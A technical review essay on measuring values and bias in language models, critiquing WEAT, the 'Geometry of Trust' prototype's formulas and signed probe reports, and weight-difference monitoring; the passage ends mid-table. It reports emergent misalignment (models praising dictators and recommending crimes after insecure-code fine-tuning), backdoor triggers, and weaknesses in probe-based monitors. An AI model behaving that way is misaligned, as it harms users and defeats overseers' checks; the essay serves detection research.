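Caliskan and colleagues designed WEAT to show that text contains human biases. Other researchers then began using it to predict how fairly software would treat people, assuming that software built on vectors with lower scores would be fairer. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) found no earlier study that had confirmed this, so they tested it on hundreds of trained models in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*.

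They started with word2vec and fastText vectors and increased the bias in some and reduced it in others, either by removing selected sentences from the training text, such as ones that pair "she" with "housekeeper", or by moving chosen words closer together or further apart after training. They then built two kinds of software on the vectors. The first works out whom a pronoun refers to, and counts as biased if it does better when a doctor is "he" than when a doctor is "she". The second detects hate speech, and counts as biased if it works better for one target group than for another.

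The WEAT score did not reliably predict bias in either task. For pronouns, it correlated moderately and positively with bias when the model used word2vec, but not when it used fastText. For English hate speech, it showed no overall relationship with bias, and the partial relationships were positive or negative depending on how the researchers had altered the vectors. In Spanish, the only positive correlation appeared in one narrow subset, and the researchers attributed it to noise. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues concluded that developers should test the application itself, though they still recommend WEAT for studying bias in human texts.

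But the word lists didn't always match the application. One compared maths with the arts, while the pronoun test was about doctors and secretaries. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, repeated the experiment with words from each application's test data. They found moderate to high correlations for some applications and little or none for others, so the mismatch explains part of the earlier failure.

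*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) tested an internal measure of gender bias that had correlated strongly with bias in applications when both used the same data set. When computed on a different data set, the measure explained only 2.5% of the variation in application bias. But if the word list has to come from the application's test data, a researcher could instead run the application on that data and measure its bias directly.

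Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, studied a similar question in eight current language models, measuring both the association and the decision from the models' behaviour. To measure association, the study gave each model only a Chilean surname and had it divide 100 points among possible levels of school or university prestige. Seven models gave elite surnames significantly more high-status points than common ones, from 7 more in Llama 4 Maverick to 62 more in Gemini 3.6 Flash. The models then scored 192 invented applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid, with only the name changing between versions.

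The surname made almost no difference to these scores. In five models, including Gemini, the effect was within a tenth of a standard deviation of zero, and the other three showed no consistent advantage for elite names. The correlation between association and decision across models was 0.20, but with only eight models the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. Gemini's result is better evidence than the correlation, because Gemini had the strongest association and still showed an effect near zero.

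The applicants came with explicit evidence and scoring weights, which left little room for a surname to affect the decision. A version without the weights also showed no reliable preference for elite names, but a preference might still appear when there is almost no evidence to go on.

### FAR AI's wellbeing experiment

WEAT compares single words, so it can't show whether a model recognises a value in a sentence that never names it. Freire, Tan and Emmons (2023) tested this for FAR AI, an AI safety research organisation, in *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings*. They used pairs of short scenarios from the ETHICS data set that people had ranked by pleasantness. In one pair, both scenarios describe someone buying a toothbrush, but the bristles feel soft in the first and hurt the buyer's gums in the second.

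In the set-up that worked best, the researchers recorded the model's vectors for two prompts and subtracted one from the other. Some templates put one scenario in each prompt. Others put both scenarios in each prompt, for example in a sentence stating that one was more pleasant than the other, and reversed their order in the second prompt. The researchers then used principal component analysis to find the axis along which the differences varied most, and kept only that axis. They used the labels only to decide which end of it meant "more pleasant".

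With OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, this one axis identified the more pleasant scenario 73.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. BERT-large, an older model trained on the whole labelled data set, reached 74.6%. The 73.7% was the best result from fourteen models and seven prompt templates. The template affected accuracy considerably, and none worked best for every model. Finding the axis from the vectors of single scenarios, instead of from differences between vectors, gave at most 68.4%.

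This is evidence that the model represents pleasantness, though some of the accuracy could come from word associations, since "hurt" is unpleasant wherever it appears. Classifying each scenario from the average of its word vectors would show how much of the 73.7% accuracy depends on understanding the whole sentence. *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings*, a 2024 paper by Freire, Tan and Gleave on the same work, is also more cautious than the 2023 article. It claims "some understanding about human wellbeing", whereas the article described "implicit representations of human utility".

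But a model can represent what people find pleasant without being disposed to provide it. The experiment can't test for that disposition, because text-embedding-ada-002 only turns text into vectors for uses such as search and doesn't give advice or make choices. Pleasantness is also a small part of what people value. For example, a painful visit to the dentist can be good for someone, and it can be wrong to tell a pleasant lie.

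### How Geometry of Trust compares value words

*Geometry of Trust* is a small, self-published software prototype that compares words using the unembedding matrices of current language models. A user supplies a list of value words, such as "innovation", "risk-aversion", "accountability" and "transparency", and the software computes a cosine for every pair. It flags near-antonyms as "contradictions" and near-synonyms as "redundancies". This comparison needs no labelled examples. Other parts of the software train probes on activations, monitor conversations and sign the results cryptographically.

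The developers call their measure a causal inner product, but the formula differs from the one that Park and colleagues derived. With U as the unembedding matrix,

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀΦv, where Φ = UᵀU.

If u is a direction in the final activation, Uu lists how much adding u would change each token's score. The formula multiplies two such lists token by token and adds up the results. Two directions therefore count as similar if they raise and lower the scores of the same tokens, which is a reasonable way to compare activation directions.

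It is close to the covariance measure that the theory recommends for them. If V is the number of tokens, μ the average row of the matrix and C the covariance of its rows, then

UᵀU = V(C + μμᵀ).

The factor V cancels in a cosine. The extra term μμᵀ is the problem because it measures how far a direction changes the average score. A direction that raises every token's score by 5 would count as very long under this formula, even though it doesn't change the model's probabilities. The developers describe the measure as weighting directions by their influence on the output distribution, but here it doesn't.

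The formula suits word vectors much less well. The mode that compares value words needs only the unembedding matrix, so the word vectors are presumably its rows. Under the theory, the right matrix for comparing these is the inverse of their covariance. Suppose the rows have ten times the variance along one axis as along another. UᵀU gives the first axis about ten times the weight of the second, but the inverse covariance would give it a tenth. The relative weights are therefore off by a factor of about 100, in favour of whatever the vocabulary has most in common.

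### Adding a constant to every row

A constant shift of the unembedding vectors leaves a model's outputs unchanged, so a measure of how the model relates two values should ignore it. UᵀU doesn't. The three-word vocabulary used earlier to illustrate the softmax had the rows (1, 1) for "fish", (1, 0) for "help" and (−1, 1) for "of". For these,

Φ = [[3, 0], [0, 2]].

Adding (1, 1) to every row changes them to (2, 2), (2, 1) and (0, 2), and the matrix becomes

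Φ = [[8, 6], [6, 9]].

| Quantity | Original rows | After adding (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of "fish", "help" and "of" | 72%, 27%, 1% | 72%, 27%, 1% |
| Cosine of "fish" and "help" | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| Cosine of "fish" and "of" | −0.20 | 0.93 |
| Cosine of "help" and "of" | −0.77 | 0.87 |

"Help" and "of" at first appear contradictory and then appear redundant, though no user of the model could notice any difference. The similarity between activation directions also changes, because Φ changes even though their vectors don't. Here the cosine between (1, 0) and (0, 1) goes from 0 to 0.71. If we use the covariance instead of UᵀU, the cosine is −0.5 both before and after.

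Subtracting the average row from the matrix and from the word vectors would stop the shift from affecting the cosines. The repository contains a script for studying the effects of centring, but the documented formula doesn't include it. For word vectors, the formula also multiplies by the variance where it should divide, and centring wouldn't fix that.

### Counting effective dimensions

The developers also ask how many independent dimensions a set of value words spans. The software puts the words' inner products in a square table, which for 13 words has 13 rows and 13 columns, and computes its eigenvalues. These show how the vectors' total squared length divides among perpendicular axes. It then summarises the eigenvalues λ₁ to λ₁₃ with a participation ratio, for which the usual formula is

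effective dimension = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ².

Thirteen equal eigenvalues give 13, and a single nonzero eigenvalue gives 1. Two eigenvalues of 3 and 1 give 16/10, or 1.6.

*Geometry of Trust* reports an effective dimension of 1.1 out of 13 for the unembedding matrix of Qwen3.5. This means one axis holds about 95% of the total, so the formula barely distinguishes the 13 value words. The developers call this a collapse and list it among the project's open problems.

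Both flaws in the formula lower the effective dimension, because the average row adds a component that every word shares, and weighting by variance enlarges the dominant axis. In the toy vocabulary, adding (1, 1) to the rows cuts the effective dimension of the three words from 1.74 to 1.06. We therefore can't infer from Qwen3.5's low figure that the model doesn't distinguish between values. Recomputing the figure with centred rows and the inverse covariance would show how much of the collapse remains.

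Representations can also collapse for reasons unrelated to values. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues tracked a related number, the effective rank, and found that models' representations collapse rapidly in an early phase of pretraining.

The developers found a higher effective dimension, 3.16 out of 13, in layer 16 activations at the last token of each text. The leading axis accounted for 55% of the total. They concluded that this layer recovers three effective dimensions and that the other 12 axes carry "real value-discriminating signal".

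The two reported numbers are enough to work out roughly what the other 12 eigenvalues were. If each eigenvalue is written as a share of the total, the effective dimension is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. That sum must therefore be 1/3.16, or 0.316. The leading axis contributes 0.55², or 0.303, which leaves about 0.014 for the other twelve. Together these hold 45% of the total, and their squares add up to the least when they are all equal, at 3.75% each:

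12 × 0.0375² = 0.017.

Even this is slightly too much, so the two figures are consistent only because they are rounded. A leading share of 54.7% and 12 equal shares of about 3.8% give 3.16. Given all the rounding, the 12 shares could differ somewhat, but none could exceed about 9%.

So the layer has one large axis and 12 small, nearly equal ones. It has no second large axis that could represent, for example, a contrast between caring for others and pursuing success. The figure of 3.16 is a kind of average over this very uneven set, so it doesn't mean that the values form three groups.

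Thirteen vectors of equal length produce this pattern if every pair has a cosine of 0.51. The leading share is then 54.7%, and the other 12 are equal. Such vectors share one component and are otherwise unrelated. The shared component could be a general idea of value, but it could also reflect how the descriptions are written or that each reading comes from the last token of a short text. The 12 smaller axes show that the 13 descriptions differ from one another, as descriptions of 13 kitchen tools also would. Running the same calculation on kitchen tools would be an easy control.

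The rise from 1.1 to 3.16 also does not show that the middle layers separate values better than the unembedding matrix, because the two figures use different inner products. The developers switched from UᵀU to the ordinary inner product for layer 16 because UᵀU is specific to the output layer. That reason is sound, but the project's instructions for training a "harmlessness" probe use UᵀU at layer 12. The two figures may also come from different models, since the documented command for reading layer 16 loads Qwen3-8B.

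### Value words before and after instruction tuning

*Geometry of Trust* also compares base models with their instruction-tuned versions. In the preliminary results, each value word's vectors in the two versions had a cosine similarity above 0.99. The developers concluded that instruction tuning doesn't collapse the geometry of values in the unembedding matrix.

The six models in this comparison include only two such pairs, Qwen2.5-0.5B and TinyLlama, and both are tiny by current standards. The result also needs a comparison with ordinary words. If the vectors for "table" and "Tuesday" barely move either, the finding is about the unembedding matrix in general and has little to do with values.

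Instruction tuning greatly changes how a model responds to requests, including harmful ones. If the value words' vectors barely change during this training, most of the change in behavior must come from other weights. A similarity of 0.99 therefore doesn't show that the model's values stayed the same, because it could be just as high whether the model learned to refuse dangerous requests or to fulfil them.

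Comparing these vectors also misses differences that come from prompts. *The Value Space* (2026), a lecture from the project, sensibly limits its claims to one deployed AI at a time, on the grounds that a medical adviser and a system managing a coral reef have different values. But a company can build a medical adviser and a tutor from the same weights by giving them different instructions. Both would have the same unembedding matrix, so comparing its rows would give the same contradictions and redundancies for each.

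### Antonyms and contradictory commitments

Even with a better formula, a negative cosine between two value words wouldn't show that a model has contradictory values. Antonyms often have similar vectors, a known problem with word embeddings, so a tool that relies on cosines could flag "honest" and "dishonest" as redundant. Attract-Repel, the algorithm that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues used to move word vectors, originally used lists from a dictionary to push antonyms apart.

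Some words with opposite meanings describe commitments that go together well. A drug company can value both innovation and risk aversion by testing many new compounds in small, careful trials. A good teacher may be strict about cheating and lenient about late homework.

Two values can also conflict when the vectors for their words are close. "Honesty" and "loyalty" are both words of praise and often appear together, so their vectors may well be close. In most conversations an assistant can be both honest and loyal, but the two conflict when an employer asks it to hide a defect from a customer. The angle between the two vectors is the same in every situation, so it can't represent a conflict that exists only in some of them.

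Finding contradictory commitments would mean putting the model in situations where two values call for different actions and recording what it does. If it always tells a customer about a defect, for example, it has a consistent priority. If its choice depends on the order in which the prompt lists the two values, its commitments are unstable, regardless of the angle between the two words' vectors.

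The software's monitoring component has a related weakness because it detects values in a conversation by the absolute value of a cosine, which discards the sign. A text whose vector points directly away from honesty scores as highly as one whose vector points towards it, so the score can show at most that a text is related to honesty.

### What a signed measurement guarantees

The most carefully developed part of the project is its system of signed reports. The software records the probe readings with a fingerprint of the model's weights and signs the record with Ed25519, a standard digital signature scheme. A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed the record and that nobody has altered it since. Anyone with the same weights, input and probes should get the same readings by repeating the calculation.

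These properties would stop a company from quietly editing an unfavourable result and would let an outside auditor check the arithmetic. *geometry-of-trust*, the project's implementation plan, also calls for numbering the reports so that a missing one leaves a visible gap. According to the documentation, the secure hardware that would protect the signing key is so far only simulated in software.

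Readings can be repeatable and signed without being valid. A bathroom scale that always reads 5 kilograms too high is repeatable, and signing its readings wouldn't correct them. The developers' plan lists several things that the prototype doesn't prove, and the first is that the probe readings mean anything about AI values.

The plan relies on a causal check to close this gap, but almost any direction would pass it. The software pushes an activation a short way along the probe's direction, then equally far the opposite way, and measures how much the output changes each time. If the two changes are similar in size, the software treats the probe as reading a real mechanism. But for a small enough push, a network's output changes roughly in proportion to the push, so the two changes would be about the same size even along a random direction. The check also doesn't measure what changed in the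 output, so an "honesty" probe would pass even if the push only made the model replace commas with semicolons.

The plan's scoring formula also has an error. It divides the smaller distance by the larger, then makes the score negative if the backward distance is larger than the forward one. Forward and backward distances of 1.01 and 1.00 therefore score +0.99 and pass, while distances of 1.00 and 1.01 score −0.99 and fail. A better test would compare the probe's direction with random directions of the same length and have judges rate whether the answers became more honest.

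The plan's measure of drift, which is meant to detect when a model has changed too much for its old probes, has the same problems as UᵀU. It divides the size of the change in Φ by the size of the original Φ. In the three-word vocabulary, the constant shift gives a drift of 3.35, far above the limit of 0.05 in one of the plan's examples, although every output stays the same. If a developer retrained every layer of a model but left the unembedding matrix alone, the drift would be exactly 0, even though the model might now behave differently. The fingerprint of the weights would still show that something had changed.

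## Reading value changes from differences between weights

To look beyond the unembedding matrix, researchers can subtract all of a model's weights before a round of training from its weights afterward. This leaves millions or billions of numbers, and it is hard to tell whether they have anything to do with values. To find out, researchers can translate parts of the change into words or compare it with the change that a known kind of training produces.

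### Translating weights into words

A weight matrix inside a layer contains many vectors with as many entries as an activation. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) proposed taking the dot product of each of these vectors with every token's row in the embedding table and listing the highest-scoring tokens. This doesn't require running the model on any text. In the three-word vocabulary used earlier, "fish" is (1, 1), "help" is (1, 0) and "of" is (−1, 1). A weight vector of (2, −1) scores 1 with "fish", 2 with "help" and −3 with "of", so "help" comes first in its list.

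What the scores mean depends on whether the vector writes to the residual stream or reads from it. If it writes, the layer adds a multiple of the vector to the activation, and the vector's dot product with a token's unembedding row shows how much it directly raises that token's score. If it reads, the layer takes the vector's dot product with the activation and responds when the result is large, so the vector's dot product with a token's input embedding shows how strongly that token would trigger it. Dar and colleagues mostly studied GPT-2, which uses the same table for embedding and unembedding. In a model with two tables, a researcher has to use the unembedding table for vectors that write and the input embedding table for vectors that read.

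The method also works on changes in weights. Dar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, or trained it further, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They trained only the top three of its twelve layers, subtracted the original weights from the new ones and projected the differences onto the vocabulary. A random sample of the differences often gave words such as "amazing", "masterpiece" and "incompetence". These words appeared in the differences for the attention query, key and value matrices and the first feed-forward matrix, but not for the two matrices that write to the residual stream.

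The word lists show what the training was about but reveal little about what the model learned to do. Dar and colleagues counted a difference as meaningful if either it or its negative gave sentiment words, so the lists don't distinguish praise from contempt. A model trained to call good films bad might well have given the same lists.

### Building an "evil" vector

Constanza Fierro and Fabien Roger presented a way to capture the direction of a change at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. They have a model answer simple questions under two system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before a conversation. One prompt asks for evil answers and the other for the opposite. They then fine-tune one copy of the model on each set of answers, leaving out the system prompts so that the copies have to learn the behaviour itself. If θ₊ is the weights of the evil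 copy and θ₋ the weights of the other, the evil vector is

w = θ₊ − θ₋.

Subtracting the second copy cancels whatever the two rounds of training have in common, such as the style of the questions. Suppose fine-tuning changes two weights, by (3, 1) in the evil copy and by (3, −1) in the second copy, so the evil vector is (0, 2). If a harmful model's weights changed by (4, 1) and a harmless model's by (4, −0.5), their cosines with the evil copy's change are 0.997 and 0.90, so the two models look almost alike. Their cosines with the evil vector are 0.24 and −0.12.

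Fierro and Roger tested the vector on emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes the original case, in which a model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code began praising dictators and recommending crimes. Presenting the same code as material for a security course largely eliminated the broad misbehaviour.

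Fierro and Roger computed the cosine between each fine-tuned model's weight change and an evil vector. Some models had been trained on datasets that cause emergent misalignment and others on control datasets. With a few exceptions, the cosine distinguished the two groups without anyone having to find a question on which a model misbehaved. Fierro and Roger built some evil vectors from the personality questions and others from the weight changes of the misaligned models. The first kind provides better evidence, because the second is built from the same sort of data it is used to detect.

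Adding the evil vector to a model's weights also changed the model's behaviour, so the vector affects behaviour as well as correlating with bad training. But the monitoring test compared the cosine with the type of training data, not with how often each model misbehaved. Fierro and Roger themselves doubt that a single, possibly unreliable number is much use in practice. They also expect the method to miss misalignment that a model reasons its way into while answering, because training wouldn't have put that misalignment in the weights as a persona.

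### What a positive cosine can mean

The choice of controls matters a great deal here. Nadaf took Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and measured how strongly it preferred misaligned answers to aligned ones on a set of unrelated questions. Nadaf then worked out which change to the weights would raise this preference fastest, and compared it with the very first training step on several datasets:

| Source of the change | Cosine with the misaligned direction |
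|---|---|
| Random direction | 0.000003 |
| Insecure code | 0.019 |
| Harmless chat | 0.023 |
| Insecure code no longer matched to its prompts | 0.032 |

Training on insecure code scores well above a random direction, but training on harmless chat scores even higher. A monitor that used only a random baseline would have flagged almost any training on real text.

Holding the code fixed worked better. In 69% of 75 groups of prompts, the first training step on insecure code raised the preference for misaligned answers more than the first step on the same code with an educational framing, though the difference was only about 7% as large as the effect the two steps shared. Behaviour didn't follow this pattern. After 375 steps, a judge model rated 1.8% to 5.2% of answers as misaligned in the models trained on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% in the models trained on the educational version. The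 structural measurement therefore detected the framing of the data but didn't predict which model would behave worse. These rates are low and the judge's scores were coarse, so the comparison is worth repeating on a model that misbehaves more.

A cosine also ignores the size of a change, which can contain much of the information. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on seven datasets and tracked how far their activations moved along seven directions, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. In Llama and Gemma, training on school maths and training on bad medical advice moved the activations in practically the same direction, differing only in distance.

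Nghiem and colleagues checked their readings against behaviour. They counted a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training, as dangerous if GPT-4o judged more than 6% of its answers to be misaligned. On 468 checkpoints from held-out datasets, a predictor using all seven readings had an AUROC of 0.989, compared with 0.760 for the overall size of the weight change and 0.937 for its size in each layer. They didn't test an evil weight vector, so their results don't directly compare the two methods. Their predictor also needs examples of dangerous training for calibration. It rarely gave advance warning, and on average it flagged the danger at about the moment the behaviour appeared.

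Even the sign of a cosine can depend on the training method. Fierro and Roger used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, because monitoring worked better with it than with full fine-tuning, which trains every weight. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), LoRA training on insecure code moved a model's activations towards a misalignment direction, while full fine-tuning of the instruction-tuned model moved them away from it, whatever data it used. The direction came from LoRA-trained models, which favours LoRA in this comparison. Still, a developer who switches methods can't assume a positive cosine means the same thing as before.

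A direction that matters in the activations also may not show up in the weights. Nadaf found a small set of "persona" directions in the activations. Removing them throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, though it also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice. But subtracting the persona component from the weight change of an already misaligned model did not stop the misbehaviour. That component made up only 0.3% of the change.

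### Reading a change without knowing what to look for

An evil vector can detect only the trait it was built for. *Watch the Weights* (2025) describes an alternative that finds the directions in which two models' weights differ most, then checks how strongly new inputs activate them. The method doesn't need the fine-tuning data. In models with a backdoor, which is a hidden trigger for a planted behaviour, it detected a median of 100% of the trigger's uses. It also detected 91.0% of questions about content that developers had trained a model to forget.

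These are easy cases because each model was trained for one specific purpose. Such training leaves traces that are easy to read (*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, 2025). Ordinary fine-tuning may change a model's values only as a side effect.

Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, studied this harder case in 213 public models, many of them fine-tuned for tasks unrelated to safety. They ran 1,523 harmful requests through each model and its original version, and a judge model scored how far each one complied. They then trained an add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe how its safety has changed. The descriptions generally improved when the add-on received the fine-tuning's contribution to each layer as a separate input, including for models and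 safety categories it hadn't trained on. However, the final judgment of "safer" or "riskier" came mainly from the original weights in the late layers, so it isn't clear how directly the add-on reads the change.

### Which matrices alignment training changes

In *The Geometry of Learning*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) studied where alignment training changes a model's weights. They compared seven base models from the Llama, OLMo, Qwen and Mistral families with versions that had instruction or preference training, for 14 comparisons in total. For each weight matrix, they took 50 directions in the residual stream, measured the share of the change that fell along them, and divided it by the share expected from chance. With 4,096 dimensions, the chance share is 50/4,096, or 1.2%, so a ratio of 2 means that only 2.4% of the change fell along those directions.

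They used two main sets of directions: input directions, along which the activations vary most, and prediction directions, to which the unembedding matrix responds most strongly.

| Matrices | Ratio for input directions | Ratio for prediction directions |
|---|---|---|
| Query and key (read from the stream) | 2.08 | 1.10 |
| Value and feed-forward input (read from the stream) | 1.36 | 1.06 |
| Attention output and feed-forward output (write to the stream) | 1.28 | 1.10 |

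The changes tend to align with the input directions, most strongly in the query and key matrices, and barely align with the prediction directions anywhere. This fits what Dar and colleagues found in GPT-2, where sentiment words appeared only in matrices that read from the residual stream.

This happens because of how training computes a change. If a matrix W turns an input a into an output y = Wa, each token contributes the product δaᵀ to the gradient, where δ is the gradient of the loss (the error that training reduces) with respect to y. For a = (2, 1) and δ = (0, 1), the product is [[0, 0], [2, 1]], and every row is a multiple of a. For a matrix that reads from the residual stream, a is an activation, and activations concentrate in a few directions whatever the training is for. For a matrix that writes to the stream, the vector on the stream side is δ instead. In OLMo-2-1B, during training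 on example responses, 50 of 2,048 directions accounted for more than half of the variance in δ, but these overlapped with the prediction directions barely more than expected by chance.

The pattern isn't specific to alignment. Ruscio and Thompson found it late in pretraining, and again when they trained three copies of one small model, one each on Wikipedia text, good responses and preference pairs. All three copies had raised ratios for the input directions in the query and key matrices, and a ratio of 1.42 for the prediction directions in the matrices that write to the stream. We can therefore use the pattern to tell that a model has had late training, but not whether it learned honesty or more facts from Wikipedia.

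Watching only the query and key matrices would also be a mistake. Instruction training achieved 83% of the usual improvement when Ruscio and Thompson allowed only those matrices to change, and 98% when they allowed only the matrices that write to the stream to change. Value training could therefore work through either group.

### When the unembedding takes shape

The unembedding matrix does most of its reorganising long before alignment training starts. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) tracked the matrix through the pretraining of three Pythia models. They described each token's row at 32 checkpoints using a few directions from one shared set, so they could see each direction grow or fade. The matrix reorganised most between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training. In OLMo-2-7B, the peak came at 1% to 3% but wasn't clearly distinguishable from chance.

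Word categories appeared at about the same time. Using the rows of Pythia-160M, He and colleagues trained probes to recognise 35 broad categories from the WordNet dictionary, such as nouns for animals. Typical accuracy rose from 50% at the start of the model's training to 87% at the end, and the probes could recognise all 35 categories by step 1,000 of 143,000. In another Pythia model, Ruscio and Thompson found that the matrices that write to the stream also lined up most closely with the unembedding at step 1,000.

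At step 512 of Pythia-6.9B's training, a probe on the final activation could tell almost perfectly whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, while the model's own scores chose between "is" and "are" no better than chance. The behavioural test was only a choice between two words, but the result shows that a model's activations can represent something before its unembedding expresses it in the output.

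Part of this delay comes from a training setting. In small models that He and colleagues trained, making the unembedding learn faster led it to develop earlier and closed the gap sooner, with little effect on the final quality of predictions.

Someone who looks only at the unembedding of a finished assistant therefore sees word categories that mostly formed in the first 1% of pretraining. They miss the changes that alignment training makes in the other matrices, and any information in the activations that the unembedding doesn't bring out. In one of Ruscio and Thompson's comparisons, the unembedding of a preference-trained version of Llama-3-8B had effectively not changed. This helps explain how value words can keep a similarity above 0.99 through instruction tuning.

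### Predicting value changes from training data

A harder test is to predict how a model's values will change before training it. Researchers in MATS, a training programme for AI safety, tried this with Olmo-3-7B, whose developers released the weights from each stage of training. To measure its behaviour, they gave the model 43,960 requests in which two values conflict. A judge model scored how far each response favoured each value, and the researchers used the logistic model described earlier to combine these results into one fitted score for each of 265 values.

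The values changed most during instruction training and the preference training that followed, and least during the final round of reinforcement learning. Olmo became more cautious during instruction training and less cautious during preference training.

To predict such changes for preference data, the team subtracted the activations for each rejected response from those for the preferred one, averaged the differences over the dataset, and projected the average onto a direction for each value. The resulting ranking of values mostly correlated positively with the ranking of actual changes. Activations helped particularly with narrow data. When the training data was buggy code, they predicted the drop in safety-related values moderately well, while a comparison based on the text alone couldn't predict it.

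Much of this success may come from detecting changes in the model's general tendency to refuse requests. Many values rise and fall with that tendency, so a method that detects only a change in refusals would already do quite well. The actual method sometimes did better. It also failed on a dataset meant to teach harmlessness. The preferred responses were safer than the rejected ones, so the activations pointed towards more safety. But the preferred responses were still much less safe than what Olmo would have written by itself, and training on them made it less safe.

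Andy Liu's *may research note* (2026) reports a test of whether the angle between two value directions predicts how training on one value affects the other. Liu chose nine rules for assistants, such as not telling white lies and not using stereotypes, and generated prompts in which following a rule conflicts with another value, such as the user's autonomy. Liu then trained a separate copy of Olmo-2-7B on each rule and measured how often every copy followed each of the nine. The effect of training on rule i on rule j is

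M(i, j) = (a(i, j) − a(∅, j)) / (1 − a(∅, j)),

where a(i, j) is how often the trained copy follows rule j and a(∅, j) is how often the original model does. If training on stereotypes raises the avoidance of white lies from 60% to 70%, the effect is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25, a quarter of the possible improvement.

Liu found a direction for each rule by taking the difference of means between responses that follow it and responses that violate it. The cosines between these directions had a rank correlation of about 0.32 with the 72 measured effects, where 1 means the two orderings are the same and 0 means they are unrelated. The cosines matched the effects better than comparisons of the rules' wording by a text-embedding model.

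The cosines correlate with the measured effects at 0.32. A correlation of 1 isn't a realistic target, because the measured effects are noisy. When Liu repeated the experiment on the same model with a different split of the data, the two sets of effects correlated at only about 0.8. The effects of training a different model, Tulu-3.1-8B, on the same rules correlated with Olmo's at about 0.63. Liu treats this as the realistic ceiling, since it shows how much one can learn by running the training on another model. The cosines reach half of that correlation without any fine-tuning, but they account for only about a quarter as much of the variation, because variation accounted for is the square of the correlation.

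The estimate is also rough. The true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 even if all 72 effects were independent, but they involve only nine rules, so they aren't independent. The best result came from directions that Liu extracted with the same style of conflict prompt as the behavioural test, which may have improved the result. A cosine is also symmetric, while the effects of training may not be. Training a model not to discriminate might reduce its stereotyping more than training it not to stereotype reduces its discrimination, and the cosine between the two directions can't predict that difference.

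## Moral, grammatical and economic good in ratings and activations

There is no agreement on how closely a model should relate honesty to loyalty, so it is hard to tell when a measurement of that relationship is wrong. Errors are easier to spot with morality and grammar, because a sentence about a cruel act can be grammatical. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether language models keep moral, grammatical and economic good separate. They use "value entanglement" to describe cases where a model's judgement of one kind of good depends on another kind that should be irrelevant, such as when a sentence gets a lower grammar score because it describes a crime. They compared ratings, text embeddings and activations for the same sentences, so their study shows how far the three methods agree.

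### The sentences and the human ratings

Cho and colleagues started from 17 actions, of which seven are moral, three neutral and seven immoral. For the first set, MoralGrammar68, they wrote each action in four versions with a growing number of errors. Two separate groups of native English speakers rated the results from −10 to 10, one group for morality and the other for grammar, with 41 raters per sentence. One action came out like this:

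| Errors | Version | Morality | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult. | −9.57 | 8.22 |
| 1 | The same, with "they was" | −8.89 | 0.14 |
| 2–3 | I abandon my children at rest stop because they being difficult. | −9.57 | −3.78 |
| 4+ | "I abandons me childrens", and so on | −8.78 | −7.43 |

The errors lowered the grammar rating by almost 16 points and moved the morality rating by less than one point. Across all 68 sentences, the two human ratings correlated at only 0.05. Among the error-free sentences, people gave the moral ones an average of 8.6 for grammar and the immoral ones 8.4.

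The second set, MoralEconomic68, combines the same 17 actions with an irrelevant object at four price levels. In one group of sentences, someone donates a kidney while noticing the nurse's watch, which is a $25 Casio in one version and a $7,500 Omega in another. Here Cho and colleagues used retail prices as the truth instead of asking people to value the objects. They designed the set so that price and morality are unrelated, so we don't know whether people would also value a watch a little less if a thief were wearing it.

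### One sentence in three measurements

Each model rated ten randomly chosen sentences at a time, with nearly the same instructions as the human raters. Across 100 such batches, each sentence got about 15 ratings per question. Qwen2.5 7B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, gave the error-free sentence about the abandoned children −3.77 for grammar, 12 points below the human rating. It gave 9.29 to a sentence about spending "my retirement saving" on clean water for villages. As printed in the paper, this is the version with one error, and people rated it 4.95.

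Outsiders can't record the activations of closed models, so the second measurement uses embeddings in their place. Cho and colleagues used two embedding models, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and Google's embedding-001, which turn a text into a single vector. To get a grammar direction, they took the vectors for phrases such as "grammatical" and "well written" and subtracted those for phrases such as "ungrammatical" and "poorly written". The moral direction contrasts phrases such as "ethical" and "morally upstanding" with "unethical" and "without honor". The grammar reading for the abandoned-children sentence is the cosine between its vector and the grammar direction. Leshinskaya and Chakroff, in *Value as Semantic Embedding*, had earlier proposed reading value from an OpenAI embedding to separate what is moral from what is pleasant.

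For the activations, Cho and colleagues built the directions from whole sentences, using differences of means. The moral direction contrasts 48 good deeds with 48 bad ones. The grammar direction contrasts correct sentences with faulty ones, such as "I go to the store everyday" and "I goes to the store everyday". For the economic direction they used objects, such as a Fabergé egg and a plastic Easter egg. A sentence t gets the reading

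p(t) = d̂ · x(t),

where x(t) is the activation at the sentence's last token in one layer and d̂ is the direction, scaled to length 1.

An example with invented numbers shows how two kinds of good can mix. Let the moral direction be (1, 0) and the grammar direction (0.6, 0.8):

| Sentence | Activation | Moral reading | Grammar reading |
|---|---|---|---|
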